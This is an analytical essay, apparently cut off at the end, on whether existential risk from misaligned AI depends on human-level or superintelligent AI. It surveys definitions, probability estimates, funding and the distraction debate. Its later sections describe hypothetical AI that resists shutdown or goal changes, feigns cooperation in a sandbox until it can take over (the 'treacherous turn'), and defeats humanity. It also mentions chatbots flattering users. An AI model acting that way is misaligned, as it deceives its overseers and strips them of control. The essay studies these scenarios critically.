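# Misaligned AI in existential risk research: how far the risk depends on human-level or superintelligent AI

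## Existential risk, misalignment and human-level AI

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and would reject. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it as a possible existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future, since at least the early 2000s. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) observed that misaligned AI is one of the most discussed risks in existential risk research, and that many of the scenarios for it assume AI of at least human level, "if not outright superintelligence". They accepted that some of those scenarios deserve attention, but objected that researchers had left out weaker systems, including ones that already existed in 2022.

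If only a superhuman machine could end humanity's prospects, governments could in principle keep the world safe from misaligned AI by stopping short of building one. That would not be enough if weaker systems could do the same damage by another route.

### What makes a risk existential

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). Victims can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to live with it, while a "terminal" harm kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal, endurable misfortune, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its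 potential".

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord later shortened this definition to a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use his wording. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes three ways humanity could lose that potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

The simplest case is extinction, for example if an asteroid several kilometres across hit the Earth and nobody survived. Under permanent disempowerment, people may survive but have no control over their future. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord illustrated what this might look like with chimpanzees, which are fairly intelligent but live at the mercy of humans. A recoverable catastrophe can be as deadly as any event in history without destroying humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom's examples are a world war fought with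 conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. The risk of losses on that scale is usually called global catastrophic risk, sometimes with a threshold such as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people.

Disempowerment differs from a recoverable catastrophe in being permanent, and nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world with the help of AI. Someone writing shortly afterwards would naturally call this an existential catastrophe, but would be wrong if the regime soon fell. Greaves also explains why extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so the worry can only be about dying out early. And if a successor, even an artificial one, had the intelligence and sentience that make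 humans special, it need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view for that successor to take humanity's place.

A risk can be existential without being likely. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people could not rule this out given what was known at the time. An AI scenario can likewise be an existential risk even if its premises are unproven, though how much weight it deserves depends on how probable they are.

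Researchers also talk about existential risk factors, which are conditions that raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one themselves. War between great powers is the standard example, since it may push states towards new weapons of mass destruction. Ord told Fitch that ruling out such a war might remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century.

### Misaligned AI and other dangers from AI

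In Bostrom's example of misalignment, people build a superintelligent machine and tell it to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing the person who posed the problem in the process. The machine is working as built, since more hardware allows more calculation and its goal doesn't include keeping people alive. Bostrom attributes the outcome to the builders mistakenly raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. They made the answer the machine's only goal, although it was just one of many things they wanted.

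Other harms from AI have different causes. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and the system may work exactly as instructed. In an accident, a glitch, fault or oversight makes a system behave in an unexpected and harmful way. The governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful", in the words Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote. For example, two states that each fear losing a race to develop AI might both skip safety precautions to keep up. This would increase the danger even if every system worked as designed and nobody intended harm.

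Misalignment is closest to an accident, since nobody wanted the result. But unlike a faulty autopilot that flies badly, a misaligned system may be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, and greater skill then makes the harm worse. Real cases could also fall into more than one category. For example, a company under pressure from competitors might release a system without checking its goals, so that a structural risk leads to a misaligned AI.

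### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly AI that performs as well as skilled people across nearly all cognitive work. The definition is approximate because writers disagree about what to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, treats it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. Expert surveys often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Other definitions are based on the mental abilities that jobs require instead of the jobs themselves.

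Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills, and they measure this by adapting tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten domains, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a system must score all 100 to count as AGI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain the results.

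A looser definition that also mentions a well-educated adult counts a system as AGI if it outperforms such a person on many cognitive tasks, and GPT-5 meets it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI against several families of definition. The evidence supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, not under definitions based on a psychological profile or on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI had replaced workers.

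The disagreement has continued as the models have improved. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026), and said so again in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus, a co-author of Hendrycks, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare it (Fortune, 2026). At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration,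 a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, who quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level" has no precise meaning, because people differ in ability, education and tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks. This seems right, and it limits what anyone can prove about the label, but it weakens arguments about risk less. As Aguilera Briones acknowledges, research on alignment and on how systems behave can proceed without the label. Someone who thinks AI could overpower humanity can likewise name the abilities it would need, such as long-range planning or breaking into computers. An AGI score may even be a misleading guide to risk. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave specialised know-how out of their tests, so a system could be the best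 hacker in the world and still fall far short of AGI as they define it.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive domains. This is a much higher standard than the Hendrycks definition, which requires only what one well-educated person can do, not the combined knowledge and skill of all such people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

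Some authors classify AI by time instead. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are actively building with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls in between. The names can mislead because Baum defines near-term AI by its feasibility but long-term AI by its capability. As Baum points out, "long-term" AI could arrive quite soon, and what counts as near-term changes as the technology advances. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that the distinction conflates four separate dimensions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen still use Baum's terms because they consider them useful when precisely defined. They use "current and near-term AI" to mean systems that need no research breakthrough.

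### The chain of premises

The usual argument that misaligned AI is an existential risk has four premises:

1. Capability: AI becomes very capable.
2. Conflict: that AI has goals that conflict with human interests.
3. Victory: it can prevail over the people who would stop it.
4. Permanence: humanity never recovers.

Bostrom makes most of this argument in a single sentence, warning that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". A review of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews attributes the risk to a future system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals that do not coincide with human flourishing. That version does not mention that the system would have to prevail over humanity or that the outcome would have to be permanent,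 though the argument still needs both.

Since all four premises must hold together, the probability of catastrophe by this route is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(conflict, given capability) × P(victory, given both) × P(permanence, given all three)

Someone who gives each factor 80% arrives at about 41%, while someone who gives each 30% arrives at less than 1%. Modest disagreements about each factor can therefore produce a large disagreement about the risk.

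The capability premise, the assumption that AI will reach or pass human level, is explicit in the first step of the argument, and later steps also depend on it. The case for victory depends on it heavily. Ord told Fitch that humans control their own destiny and that of chimpanzees because of mental rather than physical abilities, so an AI that outperformed people at almost every task would put human control in doubt. If the AI lacked this mental advantage, this argument for victory would fail, although others might replace it. Permanence is also harder to defend with a weaker AI, unless everyone is dead, because survivors could wait for the AI to fail or find a way around it.

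Conflict between an AI's goals and human goals is the part of the risk that depends least on capability, because even a program of very modest ability can have the wrong goal. If Bostrom's mathematical machine could do no more than rent server time, it would run up a large bill for its owner but would not endanger the solar system. Whether more capable AI would be more or less likely to have dangerous goals is a separate question. The answer depends partly on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources.

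The total risk from AI would not be zero even if AI never reached human level, because weaker systems could still cause a catastrophe. They could also cause one in the years before AI reaches that level. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus on the risk from these weaker systems, and propose that existing kinds of AI can already act as existential risk factors.

Researchers disagree about how far the risk depends on AI reaching or surpassing human level, and their views fall into four broad groups. One view is that the danger comes from superintelligence, because only an AI far beyond the best human minds could defeat humanity, and one with the wrong goals probably would. Another is that human level is enough, since AI systems about as able as skilled people could prevail through their numbers, their speed and the positions people give them. A third group thinks that weaker or obedient AI could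 be enough, through misuse, conflict between states or a slow weakening of the institutions that keep other dangers in check. Critics of all three views hold that nobody has given good enough reason to believe that AI will become so capable, turn against people or overcome them.

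## How much attention misaligned AI gets, and why

Publication counts are one way to check Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's remark that misaligned AI is among the most discussed existential risks. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped documents with overlapping reference lists into clusters, since papers that cite the same works are probably about similar things. They then discarded clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient, and documents that shared almost no references with the rest. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

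AI accounted for the most papers, with climate change a close second. In most years about a quarter of the publications focused on AI, and nearly all the other clusters included some discussion of it. The whole literature grew from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

Nuclear war did not form a cluster of its own, but this is a poor measure of how much scholars study it. They have studied it since 1945 without needing the vocabulary that Bostrom introduced in 2002, so a search for that vocabulary misses most of their work. Other institutions rank the dangers differently. Jehn and colleagues cite Boyd and Wilson's search of the United Nations digital library, in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war.

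The count also includes papers on AI that are not about misalignment. The AI cluster contains work on military uses, on whether digital minds deserve moral consideration, and on why the danger may be overstated, as well as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's article. But the search missed much technical work on misalignment, because researchers often post it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum instead of publishing it in journals. The first error overstates the amount of work on misaligned AI and the second understates it, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

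Only expert judgment is available on how attention is divided among AI risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe misalignment as a more prominent concern in the literature than accidents and misuse, and say that this concern typically assumes human-level AI or superintelligence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's remark therefore seems right about research that uses the language of existential risk, but not about research on global dangers in general. The amount of attention doesn't show whether the danger is real, since authors can write a great deal about a small risk.

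### How the attention grew

The idea is several decades older than the field. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that improve themselves, but the term "existential risk" dates from Bostrom's 2002 paper. In it, Bostrom roughly ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and just ahead of genetically engineered viruses. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion and gave the AI scenario one short paragraph.

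In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% for nuclear war. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014, and other authors have since cited it more often than any of the field's founding texts. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), the digital humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan credits the book, though not as praise, with bringing "fringe internet philosophy" into the mainstream. Ord's *The Precipice* reached another wide audience in 2020.

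In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. They called for preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than a hundred professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Warnings from inside AI companies became much blunter in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories called for tools to slow down automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, the post had 24.1 million views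 (Zeteo, 2026, *The AI Apocalypse?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but they are harder to use as evidence about the danger itself. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took the statements seriously, partly because the staff see models that the public does not, but admitted that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

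### Ord's estimates

The best-known attempt to compare AI with other dangers is in *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
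| All sources together | 1 in 6 |

By these figures, the risk from AI is greater than all the other risks combined. Nuclear war and climate change have low estimates partly because Ord counted only catastrophes from which humanity would never recover.

Nobody can derive such numbers from past frequencies, because none of these catastrophes has happened. Ord gave them as personal judgments after reviewing the evidence on each danger. For AI, he started with about a 1 in 2 chance that it would outperform people at almost every task within the century, which he took to be the overall view of experts. He then considered how hard it would be to give such AI the right goals. If nearly all of the danger comes from AI of that kind, a total of 1 in 10 implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance that it would end in catastrophe once built. The estimate therefore depends on Ord's premise about how capable AI will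 become, and someone who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the total.

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The true risk might then be 1 in 30 for AI and 1 in 10 for engineered pandemics, which would reverse their order. Errors of that size would not close the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war. But the factor of three is itself a judgment, and Jehn and colleagues cite two reviews which conclude that existential risk researchers often use flawed estimation methods when better ones exist.

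### The reasons given for the priority

Several of the usual reasons for giving AI priority apply to every existential risk. One is that the harm would be permanent. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but Bostrom points out that nobody can learn from a mistake that ends humanity. Another is that existential risks are neglected. Safety from extinction is a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it, so markets and individual states will probably supply too little. Bostrom was surprised in 2002 by how little systematic work existed, and Ord later estimated that humanity spends less than 0.001% of world economic output on reducing existential risk directly.

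AI is now the least neglected subject in existential risk research, so neglect has become a weak reason to study it over other existential risks, though it may be a good reason to study existential risks in general. Jehn and colleagues single out ecosystem collapse as surprisingly under-researched given its likely scale.

A reason more specific to AI is that it could adapt to what people do. An asteroid does not react when engineers build something to deflect it. As Swoboda and colleagues describe the argument, a misaligned superintelligence could anticipate human attempts to control it and counter them, so humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly. Terrorists and hostile governments also adapt, but AI is supposed to be better at it than any human opponent. This again assumes the capability premise.

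The remaining reasons are the high estimated probability and the value of the long-term future. They are easiest to assess together because advocates usually combine them in an expected value calculation, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of obtaining it.

Suppose a donor has to choose between two programmes that cost the same. One will certainly save a million people who are alive today. The other will reduce the chance of extinction from AI by one in a million. The expected benefit of the second programme is:

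expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of lives at stake

If only the roughly 8 billion people now living count, the AI programme saves an expected 8,000 lives, and the first programme is 125 times better. If future people count equally, far more lives are at stake. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) quotes a low estimate by Jason Matheny of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth. On that estimate, the AI programme saves an expected 10 billion lives and is 10,000 times better than the first programme.

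This result depends mainly on the number of future lives. If the programme reduced the risk by only one in a hundred million, a hundred times less than the donor assumed, it would still be a hundred times better than saving a million people for certain. Bostrom's largest figure, 10<sup>58</sup> simulated lives spread across the universe, would outweigh almost any doubt about the probability. But if the programme was slightly more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, perhaps by speeding up a race between states, the same number would make its expected harm enormous.

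The case does not always depend on counting future people. A programme that lowered the risk by one in a thousand would save an expected 8 million people now living, which is more than the million. That reduction is one hundredth of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate. Seth Baum, whose work Jehn and colleagues summarise, similarly concluded that near-term benefits alone can justify most measures against global catastrophes, while some make sense only with the far future included.

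The value of the future also does not explain why AI should come before other existential risks, since extinction by a virus would destroy the same future. That comparison depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much of the risk a given effort removes. If a million dollars removed the same share of each risk, Ord's figures would make work on AI three times as valuable as work on engineered pandemics and a hundred times as valuable as work on nuclear war. Estimates of the share removed are even more speculative than Ord's probabilities. The long-term future may explain why some people put extinction ahead of poverty or disease, but AI's rank above other existential risks depends on its estimated probability, which in turn depends on the capability premise.

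Many people also reject the way the calculation counts lives. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people regard a possible future person as equal to an existing one. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

### Transhumanists, donors and companies

Critics have also proposed social explanations for the priority. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote their paper, trace the field to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value exploring new forms of life beyond the present human one, including enhanced or digital minds. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible to exist, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists hold that, at least in some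 situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

Someone with all three beliefs has special reason to think about superintelligence, because it could create or prevent the future they hope for. The beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's later definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues confirm the historical link. One of their ten clusters is on transhumanism, and they note that many early researchers, including Bostrom, had direct connections to it.

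This helps explain why these people noticed AI before others did, but it does not show that they were wrong. Cremer and Kemp say explicitly that an unrepresentative moral view may still be correct, but they think relying on a single such view is risky. Concern about AI can also be justified without that view, because the death of everyone alive matters under almost any moral theory.

Money may have reinforced the early interest. According to Cremer and Kemp, the Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The largest donor they list is Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By December 2021 it had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, compared with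 $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. O'Sullivan argues that ideas about superintelligence spread because a wealthy movement, effective altruism, gave them money and access to government, rather than because experts broadly agreed on their urgency.

Donors with an interest in AI can increase the number of people who study it. But they may have chosen AI because the arguments convinced them, in which case the arguments are as much a cause of the funding as a result of it. The donors have not silenced criticism either. Cremer and Kemp wrote their criticism while at institutes that such donors had supported, and Open Philanthropy paid for the review in which Jehn and colleagues recommend more research on subjects other than AI.

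O'Sullivan mainly criticises the AI companies, and writes, "The loudest prophets of superintelligence are those building the very systems they warn against". O'Sullivan thinks these predictions serve the companies in three ways. They make the companies' products seem immensely powerful, which supports high valuations. They present the companies as humanity's guardians, whom governments should trust instead of restraining. And they give each company an excuse to hurry, since a less careful rival might otherwise build superintelligence first. O'Sullivan's best example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies stop talking about saving humanity as soon as it conflicts with profit.

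The companies have something to gain. When Coxon resigned, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reported a possible valuation of close to $2 trillion for Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen note the suspicion that the two firms exaggerate the danger to raise their value and to obtain regulation that favours established companies, but reply that dozens of employees have sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives are more afraid in private than they admit to the press.

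Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. They also note that many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics and others without AI executives' financial interests.

The dates are another reason to doubt that company interests explain all the attention misaligned AI gets. Bostrom put superintelligence fourth on the list in 2002, thirteen years before OpenAI was founded, so companies did not invent the concern, though they may have amplified it. If commercial pressure does defeat a board that tries to restrain its chief executive, people who fear misaligned AI have more reason to worry, so the episode at OpenAI doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. O'Sullivan accepts that thinkers in this tradition clarified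 questions of control and long-term risk, and objects mostly to what happened to their ideas in business and politics.

### Whether the attention distracts from present harms

Even sincere concern about misaligned AI could do damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A UK House of Lords committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and also objects, on behalf of the global South, that the fear of extinction attracts investment to wealthy countries' digital industries while poorer countries bear the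 costs.

O'Sullivan makes the objection most concretely. Amazon uses handheld devices to dictate its warehouse workers' movements, and content moderators, many of them in poor countries, suffer psychological trauma from the material they review. O'Sullivan argues that governments have meanwhile focused on speculative future systems. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI mentions civil rights and labour but places its strictest duties on the developers of very large models.

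Swoboda and colleagues cite the same executive order as evidence on the other side, because it deals with bias, fraud and job losses. They also point to California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Both descriptions of the order are accurate, but neither side shows whether it would have done more about present harms if nobody had been worried about extinction.

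*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides evidence on public opinion from three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing the samples for ideology and gender. They assigned participants to four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

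Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis were true, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences Hoes and Gilardi found. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P-values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

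| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

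Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the critics predict. It narrowly misses significance, and it did not recur in the larger experiment in June. The only significant result is in the opposite direction. The headlines warning of extinction did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. Yet in all four groups of the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

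This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the slower effects critics describe. Participants read five headlines once, while the public has had years of such coverage. Participants could also give every danger the highest rating, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether distraction affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

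On funding, the Open Philanthropy grants show that a large donor favoured AI over other catastrophic risks, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to warehouse workers or content moderators. On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues give examples of governments acting on present harms. These examples rule out complete neglect, but present harms may still have lost some attention. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are likely. For instance, a regulator worried about present harms might require developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, while one worried about extinction might consider this work ineffective and spend its budget elsewhere.

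## The view that superintelligence would defeat humanity

Some researchers think the main danger comes from AI far more capable than humans, which could defeat all of humanity combined and would do so if it had the wrong goals. Bostrom made this case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

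Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and Soares is its president. Collier writes in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of their book, that Yudkowsky at first meant to build a superintelligence and only later set out to prevent one. Yudkowsky and Soares feared superintelligence, not the AI systems that existed when they wrote.

### MIRI's four steps

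MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the fullest short statement of the argument, begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at human level. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but engineers can often give an AI ten times more computing power by connecting more chips. AI could also speed up AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion.

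These are good reasons to think that human ability is not an upper limit, but weaker reasons to expect AI to pass through the human range quickly. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from millions of games against itself, but nobody can run millions of trial wars or elections. MIRI assumes that science, strategy and persuasion will follow Go's pattern.

The second step is that a superintelligence would pursue goals. MIRI means that it would keep steering the world towards a particular outcome, whether or not it had feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plans when its opponent blocks them but always playing to win. An AI that could manage a long engineering project would need similar persistence, and companies are trying to build such systems because they would be useful. Such an AI would treat people who got in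 its way as obstacles. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would make the goal harder to reach.

To be dangerous, a superintelligence would need goals that extended to the wider world and had no natural stopping point. Skill alone does not imply such goals. Stockfish plays chess far better than any human, yet it does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program, because it plans only chess moves. A superintelligence could plausibly have such goals, however, since long projects require planning about the wider world.

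The third step is that the AI's goals would be wrong. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing in its goals, and nobody can reliably read its goals from those numbers. MIRI distinguishes "outer alignment", the problem of choosing a safe goal, from "inner alignment", the problem of getting the AI to adopt any chosen goal, and considers the second more fundamental. Its main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that once led them to a good diet and now leads many of them to junk food. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals fit its developers' wishes during training but diverge from them once the AI has new options.

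MIRI assumes that the mismatch would be large enough to be fatal and that developers would not correct it in time. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and change course. Collier adds that current models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She also argues that when these models have harmed people, the causes have been easy to understand. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people using them. MIRI answers that an AI can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics. This is true, and it makes passing the test weak evidence of good values, but it does not show that the AI's values are bad.

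Finally, MIRI argues that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. People need land, food, air and sunlight, all of which the AI could use for something else. People could also threaten it by building a second superintelligence. Even if the AI did not see people as a threat, waste heat from its industry might make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Some optimists reply that the AI would gain more by trading with humans, as a rich country can gain from trade with a poor one. MIRI responds that the AI could replace humans instead, as people replaced most of their horses with cars.

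To show that the AI could win, MIRI compares it, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments take time, so their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, but MIRI expects them to need fewer tests and to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which they could develop quickly. The argument assumes that the AI could turn this thinking into physical power before anyone could stop it.

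The members of this imaginary nation think like very good human scientists, and their advantage comes from their speed and numbers. MIRI's minimum case for superintelligence is therefore close to the claim that enough human-level AI, running fast enough, could defeat humanity.

MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon. If the four steps were equally probable, each would need a probability of about 97%, given the steps before it, to reach a total of 90% (0.974<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.90). Someone who gave each step 90% would get a total of only 66%, and could therefore find every step likely but still think MIRI is far too certain.

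### Bostrom's treacherous turn

To defeat humanity, an AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let it rule the world. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, compared it to the advantage that Cortés and Pizarro had in the Americas, where a few hundred Spaniards conquered empires of millions. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from disease and local rebels. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also find human allies, and might end up in charge after a war between human factions.

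*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book, describes how people might let an AI gain such an advantage. For years, machines become safer as they get smarter. Driverless cars crash less often as their software improves, and more precise military robots kill fewer bystanders. People who predicted disaster look foolish. A research team then builds a general AI that can improve itself, and tests it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment. The AI cooperates more reliably as its intelligence grows, so the team lets it out. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it begins to reshape the world according to its own goals. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn".

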